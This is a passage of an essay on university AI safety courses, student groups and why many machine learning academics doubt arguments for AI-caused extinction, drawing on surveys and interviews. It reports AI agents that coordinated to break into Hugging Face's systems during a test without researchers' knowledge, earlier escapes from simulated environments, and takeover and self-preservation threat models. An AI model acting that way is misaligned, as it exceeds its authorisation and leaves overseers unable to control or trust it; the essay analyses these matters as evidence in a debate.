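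A student from a safety group would recognize much of CS120, which covers how to encode human preferences in AI, how to study a model's inner workings, and how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. But the course deals mainly with current systems. It also covers fairness and the limits of data, and includes a lecture called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". It isn't organized around the risk of extinction, which was the central concern for many founders of the student groups.

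Another Stanford course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, comes much closer to the founders' concerns. Students ask why an AI much smarter than people might not do what its operator intends, and whether this could be catastrophic. The instructors exclude bias in AI products, misinformation and deliberate misuse from the course. They recommend that students first take a graduate course in machine learning and another on agents, which would rule out most people in an introductory fellowship.

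Junior scholars do some of this teaching. In the winter of 2025, Lamparth and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student, gave all the lectures in a Stanford course on AI governance. The course page also lists Edwards and the computer science professor Sanmi Koyejo as instructors. Koyejo's team had won a prize for a paper on whether the sudden new abilities of AI models are a mirage, work that doesn't obviously mark him as an "aligned" professor. The final lecture was to cover arguments for and against the idea that AI poses an existential risk. This arrangement is less work for a senior professor than teaching the course alone, but a course that depends on postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students could end when they leave.

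A professor led Harvard's course, which was far more selective. Barak announced it in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) for students at Harvard and MIT, who can register for each other's courses. Applicants had to complete a "homework zero" that involved reproducing a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing begins to behave badly in unrelated ways. The staff received 274 interest forms for about 70 places. Around half of those admitted were experienced undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students.

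In the official course evaluation, students gave the class an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). Only 35 of the 65 students listed answered that question, and the staff had selected students for their interest in the subject, so a high rating isn't surprising. In a separate anonymous survey, which the head teaching assistant summarized with ChatGPT, some of the 21 respondents wanted more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims.

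Barak acknowledges a potential conflict of interest in teaching AI safety while working on alignment at OpenAI. He tried to offset it with speakers from elsewhere, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the independent organizations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, though he admitted that OpenAI speakers were easier for him to get. Most of the outside speakers work on AI safety for a living, so they differ more in employer than in opinion about whether the field's central worries are sound.

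Other universities teach the subject differently. At Princeton, Elad Hazan's seminar covers both existential and social risks, and in a later seminar, *COS 598A*, debates about research papers make up 35% of the grade. MIT's *C42 AI Alignment* combines computer science with political theory, and covers fairness, pluralism and democratic input. UMass's *CS 690S* (2026) focuses on machine learning methods for aligning a system's behavior with human values. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) was a five-day intensive course, a format that takes fewer resources for a university to try out the topic.

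Some of these courses had outside help. Open Philanthropy gave a course development grant for a Princeton philosophy seminar on existential risk, according to *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023). The instructor of a UCSD course writes in *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) that Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave students access to its model-training tool, and that sponsors don't influence content or grading. After the Harvard course ended, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving offered possible help with administrative costs to faculty and graduate students who wanted to run a version of it elsewhere. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of the student groups, so it may also support courses that compete with them.

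### Whether courses replace the groups

Courses are better than the groups at getting students to finish research projects. Harvard's students finished about 23 final projects in roughly a month, each with a five-to-ten-page paper and a poster, while Georgia Tech's organizers struggled to get two good papers out of six projects. Course projects don't have to be publishable, and some of Harvard's reproduced known results with small changes. But grades, deadlines and compulsory meetings with a teaching assistant dealt with the problem Georgia Tech's organizers describe, that students agreed to do research and then didn't find the time.

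The introductory fellowship looks safer. AISST had a curriculum for the fall of 2025, when Barak was teaching, and opened applications for another round in the spring of 2026. The two programs mostly suit different students. A newcomer can join a reading group to find out whether the subject is interesting, while Barak's applicants had to reproduce a research result before the first class. The head teaching assistant doubted that the course would have gone as well if it had been for undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades. An easier course like CS120 is a closer substitute for a fellowship, but nobody seems to have published figures on whether applications to Stanford's group fell after that course began.

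Courses and student groups also seem to support each other. Hazan's course site, *AI Safety & Alignment*, lists the student group Princeton AI Alignment among its resources, which is a mild endorsement. At Harvard, one of the students who help run AISST took Barak's course. He is one of the three students, Jay, Natalia and Atticus, who wrote the introduction in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, where he says he hoped to learn about important threats he might have overlooked. A group whose organizers have studied with a professor will probably run better reading groups, and it has someone on the faculty who knows them.

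Courses are less likely to replace the personal side of a group's work. Mukobi promised that the organizers would do all they could to get core members a job in alignment, and the leaders of Georgia Tech's group meet individually with about four new people a week, partly to talk about changing careers. A professor with 70 students can't do that for all of them, and many professors would think it improper to push students toward one cause. If faculty take over most of the teaching, the groups could become more like career networks, and skeptical professors may find them harder to support.

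For now, demand at Harvard exceeds what the course can handle. About 200 people filled in the interest form but didn't end up in the class, more than AISST's fellowship usually attracts in a semester. Some of them had probably already applied to the fellowship. The rest would be an obvious audience for AISST if Barak's staff were willing to pass on an invitation.

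## Why many machine learning academics doubt the extinction argument

A professor may turn down a student's safety project because the lab is full, but many professors also think the argument that AI could cause human extinction is weak. The argument runs roughly as follows. Companies will build AI systems that plan and act more effectively than people do. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with no one able to switch the system off, so the system will tend to seek both. Because of this tendency, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the system may work against the people who try to control it, and if it is much more capable than they are, they will lose.

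A skeptic needs to reject only one of these steps. Academics also object to how safety researchers have argued for the steps, and some of these objections are stronger than others.

### No demonstrated route

Machine learning researchers usually expect a claim to come with an experiment or a proof, and nobody can run an experiment on extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about short passages on AI. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives. If so, the extinction argument would fail where it assumes that a system has a goal to protect. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objects to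 "baseless speculation about human extinction" that doesn't specify a mechanism.

Part of the disagreement is about method. Field borrows a distinction from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. An engineering approach starts from problems that existing systems already have, while a philosophical approach reasons about very advanced systems without knowing many of the details. Machine learning departments mostly train people in the engineering approach. Their caution also has a history, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher. The field got a bad name for promising too much before the "AI winters", and afterwards it came to prefer rigorous results to predictions. The researcher recalls a gathering of academics and futurists, less than a decade ago, where a young woman sat down and immediately asked when the intelligence explosion would happen.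 (She meant a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.)

In International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of deep learning, suggests that an AI could design viruses, carry out cyberattacks, or cause chaos just by talking to people. A full account of how AI could cause extinction would also explain why an AI would use these possible weapons on everyone and why people would fail to stop it.

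A better reply is that the skeptic asks too much by demanding a route to extinction. If you play chess against a grandmaster, you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. That seems right, but it assumes you already face a much stronger opponent, and the skeptic doubts that anyone will soon build one.

The two sides disagree mainly about future systems, not present ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he also said that the risk from today's models is low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports. Pointing out that current models can't cause extinction therefore doesn't answer him. The dispute is over how different future systems will be, and past experience offers some support to each side. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*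 argues that the lesson of AI research was long that intelligence isn't quite what people had assumed, but that the recent lesson has been that some methods work much better than expected.

### Humans in the loop

Paul Edwards, the Stanford fellow who expected his university to offer a regular alignment class, is an interesting skeptic because he studies extinction. He spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, wrote his first book on the military origins of AI, and calls himself "an apocalypse guy". In 2018 he and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine and infectious disease, took the opportunity to develop a freshman class on preventing human extinction. The class covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave them more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which by 2023 was sponsoring a student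 AI safety group.

Edwards expected his students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he considers "ultraserious", but some worried more about an AI that might destroy mankind. In a 2023 article reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, he said that AI taking over all the computers it would need to do that was "not happening". He said there were "too many humans in the loop", and would be for another 20 or 30 years.

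One objection is that even a capable AI would struggle to cause a catastrophe because it would depend on people. People run the power stations, repair the data centers and guard the weapons, and an AI that killed them would soon lose its electricity. Even a very clever program might be stuck if people could refuse to cooperate. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed with a related claim, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and the academics' average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

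The best reply to Edwards's objection is that people may hand over control voluntarily. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on societal-scale risks from AI, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people give AI more power as they automate more of the economy, and already let it make some decisions about whom to kill in war. According to the same article, some AI agents now contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. An AI could also persuade or deceive the humans in the loop. Edwards's objection would be much stronger if he showed that these people would notice a problem and be willing to act on it.

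His figure of 20 or 30 years is also a forecast, and he gave no method for it. Even if he is right, humans would begin to leave the loop between about 2043 and 2053, when most of his students would still be working.

Luby taught the same class but seemed to find the arguments about AI persuasive, and he rearranged his lessons to help students see the imminent risks. He said no one needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. The two men had the same grant and taught the same students, so funding alone can't explain either Edwards's doubts or Luby's worry.

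By 2023 Edwards had come to think, because of ChatGPT, that there should be room to think about AI safety, though he still considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI. He doesn't seem to have said in public since then whether the spread of AI agents has changed his mind. He helped teach Stanford's AI governance course in 2025, which shows that he stayed interested in the subject but is little evidence of his current views on extinction.

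### Forecasts that nobody can check

People who work on AI safety often state a P(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI will end very badly. Machine learning researchers may reasonably ask where the number comes from. Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which argues for taking such risks seriously, concedes that no one has an objective probability. It also notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader catastrophe, so two people who give the same number may be predicting different things.

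Many of the forecasts rely on extending a trend. One of Field's respondents objected that extending Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. Trends do stop, so anyone extending one should explain why it won't stop before the point they are predicting.

Extinction forecasts are also hard to test. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and humanity is still alive then, the forecast has not failed, because it gave survival a 90% chance. Extinction forecasts can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A weather forecast for a single day has the same problem, but forecasters make thousands of them, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days they gave a 10% chance.

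A partial solution is to score the same people on questions that can be answered sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI, then measures how accurate those predictions were, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. A good record of predictions about next year's AI models is some reason to trust a person's judgment, though perhaps not much on whether humanity will survive.

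Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, gives a stronger reply in its *FAQ*. Governments have to decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, and either choice rests on a guess about the future. A professor who tells students to ignore extinction is also guessing. The logic seems correct to me, and it limits the objection's force.

 It tells against precise numbers, including a confident zero, but it can't show that the risk is small.

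### Arguments that grew up on forums

Much of the early writing on extinction appeared on online forums rather than in journals. Edwards noticed that the forums had their own kind of peer review, in which authors revised their text in response to comments. He thought the writing was "really readable", but experts had not vetted the ideas with the usual precision. He described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

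Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, told the Washington Post that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas. Reading groups, grants, travel and shared offices created a close-knit community, whose members can easily mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation. This is a good reason for outsiders to check the arguments, though it doesn't show that any of them is false. Machine learning departments are close-knit too, and their members' careers depend on AI going well.

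The complaint about journals is weaker than it was. Field's bibliography includes a 2017 conference paper on whether an AI would let people switch it off, and a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 23 co-authors. Machine learning researchers also often read unreviewed preprints. But a reviewed paper usually tests one step of the argument, and a reviewer who approves a paper about off switches hasn't endorsed the claim that AI will kill everyone. Edwards could still fairly say that the argument as a whole has had less expert scrutiny than its parts.

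### Interviews and a small survey

The objections above come from individuals, and several researchers have tried to find out how common they are. In March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about their views on AI risk. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical material written by people in their own field. The interviews are now mainly useful as a record of the kinds of objections researchers raised.

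Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the most common ones into nine statements. He then emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% responded, two-thirds of them academics. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

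| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

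The academics in this sample leaned only slightly toward thinking the risks are overstated, and most respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. A professor can hold both views. "Catastrophic" also covers much more than extinction, so the 77% doesn't measure agreement with the student groups' founders.

Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

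Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four passages to read, including one by the AI textbook author Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. The passages had no clear effect on what people believed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives organizers another reason to doubt that a skeptical professor just hasn't heard the argument.

The sample has other problems. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final third of the survey. People with strong opinions on either side may have been more likely to reply.

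Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among them were more skeptical about explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress.

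### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey than Field's in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the results in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

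In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. A modest change in opinion can double the median in this way because people tend to answer with round numbers.

The researchers also disagreed widely. According to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. The 2023 answers were similarly scattered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares them with the answers of AI models, reports that the middle 90% of human answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Given this spread, a student can't honestly tell a professor that "experts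 think the risk is 10%".

These researchers worried more about other risks than about extinction. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Thirty-four percent would have been most optimistic if AI progressed faster, and the same share if it progressed slower. But 72% wanted more AI safety research. That is probably the most useful figure for a student group, because a professor can support such research without accepting the extinction argument.

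Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, since a researcher can give a disaster a 10% chance and still name a current problem when asked an open question.

### The complaint about framing and funding

Critics of the 2023 survey, which used nearly the same questions, argued that AI Impacts had biased it toward alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Other researchers pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of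 effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace's reply is strongest on who took part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered payment so that people without strong opinions would also respond. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5%, the same as everyone else. If worried people had been overrepresented, the two groups' answers should have differed.

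Dietterich himself shows that some skeptics refuse to take part, but it would take many of them to change the median much. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Grace says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the survey's budget goes to paying respondents. Readers have to take some of this on trust. A better defense is that outsiders can inspect the questions, and that the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, has passed peer review.

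The complaint about framing is only partly right. None of the three versions of the extinction question asks respondents to assume that superhuman AI will exist. One version names a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and another limits the period to 100 years. All three produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. But they share a format, which may matter more than the wording. AI Impacts cites a 2023 experiment that gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million.

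Grace answers that the effect has appeared only once, and that many researchers gave figures well above 5%, which would be strange if they meant a tiny probability. That is a reasonable defense, but a direct test would be better, and AI Impacts could run one by randomly giving half of its next sample the "1 in X" format.

In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Since the wording of similar questions can shift the answer by 56 years, the answers can't be treated as very precise. The survey still shows that many AI researchers don't regard extinction as a negligible risk, which was the claim Grace most wanted to test.

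### An audience at Harvard

A much higher figure comes from an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and the moderator, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%.

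About 180 people attended, and the figures come from the 89 who completed both surveys. Only eight of them were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject. Another 13 were students or postdocs, and 13 were retired. The results therefore don't represent Harvard's faculty or students. The organizers had also advertised the talk to a bookstore's mailing list as well as to the university, and people who go to a talk about a book with that title are probably more worried about AI than most people.

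Kestin and Soares also changed the question, which they took from AI Impacts, by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in would give a higher answer to this version than to the original. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move from one range to the next. Most people didn't change their answer, and the average rose by only about six points.

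Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits and add that the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. None of the ten people who called themselves experts on the argument moved toward the speaker's view, and two moved away from it, but ten people are too few to show much.

A 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, which Kestin and Soares cite for comparison, is a better source on student opinion. About 40% of the undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 93% of the audience before the talk. The undergraduate survey is older, and opinion may have changed since.

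### Whether the 2026 break-ins answer the skeptics

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, and other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr. Because the agents broke into a real company's systems to solve a problem, the incident is stronger evidence of unauthorized action than the laboratory experiments safety researchers had relied on, in which models escaped from simulated environments.

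The incident weakens the objection about human control the most. Edwards claimed that people would remain in the loop, but the people in charge of the test didn't know what the agents were doing. Hubinger's worry that companies can't control much more capable systems looks more reasonable after a failure with current ones.

A break-in like this one is at most an early step toward human extinction. The agents were pursuing a task, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they tried to harm anyone or to keep power for themselves. To threaten humanity, an AI would also have to keep its access after people noticed, gain control of physical equipment or of people who could use it, and continue while governments tried to stop it.

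The more surprising the incident would be if AI were never going to threaten humanity, the more it should raise someone's estimate of the risk of extinction. Suppose a professor starts at 5% and thinks such a break-in is twice as likely in a world where AI eventually causes extinction as in one where it doesn't. Her estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If she thinks careless companies would have break-ins like this in either world, and that they are only 1.1 times as likely in the first, it should rise to about 5.5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how two people can accept the same facts about Hugging Face and still disagree about extinction.

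Academics seem to have said little in public about that inference. Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He can now cite the break-in as an example of something close to that. Hinton gave his 10% estimate after the break-in, but the reasons reported in International Business Times Australia concern what a smarter-than-human AI could do. On the other side, Dietterich responded to the 2023 survey by calling for a careful analysis of each risk, and that call applies equally to the break-in. No skeptical academic seems to have published an analysis that takes the incident into account.

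Some people outside universities have become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In September 2026, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 100 million views. But *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had already given much the same warning to far smaller audiences, and that audience size isn't evidence for the claim.

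The AI Impacts survey is too old to show whether the break-ins changed researchers' minds. A small online poll of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 gives a first indication. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. But a "major risk" is vaguer than extinction, and most respondents thought the main dangers lay in how people would use AI.

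A student who presents the Hugging Face break-in to a skeptical professor as proof that AI will kill everyone will probably lose the argument. The same incident is a good reason to study how to monitor and contain AI agents, and the professor could supervise that work without changing her mind about extinction.

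## How groups earn credibility with machine learning students

Students are usually easier to interest in AI safety than their professors. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) describes conversations he had with 100 to 200 academics, mostly doctoral students, while he was a doctoral student himself. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, although he had spoken to only a handful of professors. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on.

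A student who has trained a model and watched it fail can judge some of what a group tells them, so the group can gain or lose their respect at several points between the first email and a finished research project.

### The invitation

Some invitations lead with the danger. Northwestern's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) told applicants that the course was mainly about preventing catastrophic risks from future AI, which it described as neglected relative to their scale. The course required no technical background. Harvard's group, AISST, leads with the research. Its fellows read papers on specific parts of the alignment problem and should already know what a deep neural network is. Other invitations lead with an opportunity. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* offered "exceptional" computer science students at Purdue a choice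 of more than 20 research projects with experienced mentors.

Nobody seems to have compared these approaches on one campus, but Hobbhahn's experience favors the technical one. People were less likely to take him seriously when he introduced the subject through extinction, and more likely to find it interesting when he began with interpretability or the difficulty of controlling a system. He eventually stopped mentioning extinction unless someone asked. These are one person's impressions from before ChatGPT, and students now used to chatbots may react differently.

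Some people join because of warnings about extinction. The economics undergraduate who founded the University of Toronto's group had learned about the problem in high school and felt it was urgent. My guess is that such warnings attract fewer machine learning students than a technical puzzle does, but that those who come are more likely to stay because they share the group's concerns. An offer of a career or a mentor probably attracts the widest mix of students, including those who mostly want something to put on their résumé.

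Hobbhahn's approach seems honest enough in a conversation, where the other person can ask why any of this matters. Students reading a web page don't have that chance, so a group that cares mainly about extinction should say so there, even if the page opens with interpretability.

Who passes on the invitation also matters. In Christchurch, New Zealand, the university's computer science society helped the organizer of a small course reach most of the participants, according to *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*. Georgia Tech's group reached programmers by running a track at the university's main AI hackathon. Yixiong writes in *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* that the track was about evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. About half of those who submitted a project later joined the introductory fellowship or became engaged members. They were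 probably already more interested than most students, but they had tried a safety problem before anyone asked them to accept an argument about extinction.

### A broad definition at British Columbia

The founders of the University of British Columbia's group began with a broad definition of AI safety, which covered bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes the group's first academic year, 2024–25. The founders had hoped to get one to three students excited about the subject, but their events averaged more than 30 people, and about 50 took part in their programs. Department newsletters were by far the best way to reach students. Booths at two club fairs added about 100 interested people but often missed the most promising students.

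The founders think the broad definition helped, because many students there care about discrimination and fairness. But it also meant that members who worried mainly about extinction were consistently outnumbered by those who wanted to talk more about present-day harms, which wasn't why the founders had started the club. The founders later focused the programs on extreme risks, and they aren't sure how well members received the change.

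Lucy and Josh advise groups to communicate precisely and decide early which risks to focus on. That seems right beyond British Columbia too, since Hobbhahn often met academics who thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Lucy and Josh also suggest that a group focused on catastrophic risks start small, make large-scale risks part of its culture, and only then expand. I'm less sure about this. It would prevent disputes over the group's focus, but a skeptical student who joined later might find the settled consensus hard to question.

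Two seniors at Bowdoin College took a different approach with their AI Impact Club, which meets weekly to discuss ethics, current events and AI tools. In *Beyond the Hype and Fear* (Coughlin, 2026), one of them said they wanted students to "come to their own conclusions", which is easier for a club that doesn't need its members to change careers.

The founders of the British Columbia group hoped for career changes and tried to measure them. In the first term of the introductory technical program, participants anonymously rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The mean was 3.41 among 22 responses at the first session and 3.69 among 16 at the seventh. The median was 3.5 both times.

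Even this small rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The survey was anonymous, so the founders couldn't match each person's two answers. If the 16 people who answered at the end had all answered at the beginning too, and the other six original respondents had averaged about 2.7, the mean would have risen by the same amount without anyone changing their answer.

The result surprised Josh, who believed AI had a double-digit chance of causing extinction within a decade and had expected strong arguments to persuade many students to change their career plans. He suggests that the jobs seemed out of reach, that some students had to consider money or family, and that others weren't convinced enough to train without pay. A student can accept the whole argument and still take an ordinary software job, so career plans are a poor measure of whether the group was credible.

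The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group helped lead at least some of them there. That is a good result for a new club, and more than the four people the founders had hoped for within two years. The group may have made a large difference to a few students and almost none to the rest.

### The reading list

The best-known evidence on what machine learning researchers like to read about AI safety is a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022). Gates asked 28 researchers with papers at leading conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. A series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment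 could be hard ranked second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk ranked last. Respondents often complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative, or dwelt too much on fears, and they wanted empirical evidence.

The study has limits. The participants knew who had written each piece and all received them in the same order, and Gates's own talk took second place. They were also published researchers, while student groups mostly teach beginners. The broad pattern fits Hobbhahn's experience, except that he found detailed arguments like Cotra's usually worked well. This may be because he could answer objections in conversation as soon as they came up, which isn't possible in an essay.

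One commenter on the study suggested that the researchers may have disliked some of the readings because the arguments were weak, in which case a friendlier version would only hide the problem.

In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), a Finnish data scientist describes in detail the readings that failed to convince her. She had a master's degree in computer science and joined her university's EA club after graduating. Someone there recommended Paul Christiano's papers, and she found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he had co-written. It looked to her like a list of good engineering practices that companies would adopt anyway. She then borrowed *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI much smarter than people, and soon gave up on it.

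Neither the technical paper nor the philosophical book persuaded her. She needed a reason to think that ordinary engineering wouldn't fix the problems in the paper before they became dangerous. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* describes a similar difficulty with a more technical curriculum. The course taught many useful concepts, but the reviewer struggled to connect many of its parts to the overall idea of safety.

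This may be why the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative plans to devote less of its fellowship to technical papers and more to strategy and the reasons for working on safety. The plan is compatible with Gates's findings, though it seems to contradict them, if a course starts with a failure that students recognize from their own work. The discussion leader can then ask whether the failure would persist in a more capable system and assign a paper that tests part of the answer. Doctoral students will probably take the paper more seriously than a blog post, as Hobbhahn found they did even when a paper hadn't been peer reviewed.

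### The discussion leader

Yixiong and Parv report that Georgia Tech's fellows most valued discussion leaders who knew a lot about AI safety and were good with people. The two think it is worth paying a stipend to attract such leaders. In Columbia's group, members with research experience in AI safety, including graduate students, lead the course described in CAIAC's *Advanced Technical Fellowship*.

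The Finnish data scientist's experience shows how a lack of technical knowledge can hurt a group's credibility. The first two people in her club to raise AI risk with her had both studied philosophy, and she spent an hour at lunch explaining to one of them how machine learning works. After that, he would have had a hard time persuading her. She isn't sure that the club's computer science students would have done better, since she had much more machine learning experience than they did.

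She also hid her doubts. She liked the EA movement and was afraid of concluding that one of its main concerns didn't matter, so she told herself and others that she lacked the knowledge or talent to have an opinion. A discussion leader could easily have taken this for modesty. Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs* encourages newcomers to ask "dumb" questions, which is sensible, but some students also need to hear that they can finish the course and still disagree.

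Hobbhahn found it easier to engage with criticism after he stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some people worry. In these conversations, academics pointed him to research on robustness and interpretability that he hadn't known about, and found steps missing from his argument.

Long conversations with researchers helped change the mind of a Carnegie Mellon student who attended a workshop run by the MIT and Harvard groups in March 2026. In *Are we cooked?* (2026), he writes that he arrived thinking companies used the AI race with China mainly to escape regulation, and that expecting the world to end was a bad reason for students to drop out. He left thinking there were real reasons to believe AI might soon automate all research. He still wanted to go to graduate school, favored strong regulation, and thought the community paid too little attention to outcomes other than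 extinction.

It is hard to say how much the arguments contributed to this. On the second day he spent nearly every minute from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day thinking and talking to other people, many of whom expected very rapid progress. Only one of that day's speakers came from academia. Afterwards he felt "alone" for several days, and he learned that other attendees of these workshops feel the same way. A student who changes his mind in that setting should probably recheck the arguments after some sleep, with someone who disagrees.

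### What Georgia Tech's figures measure

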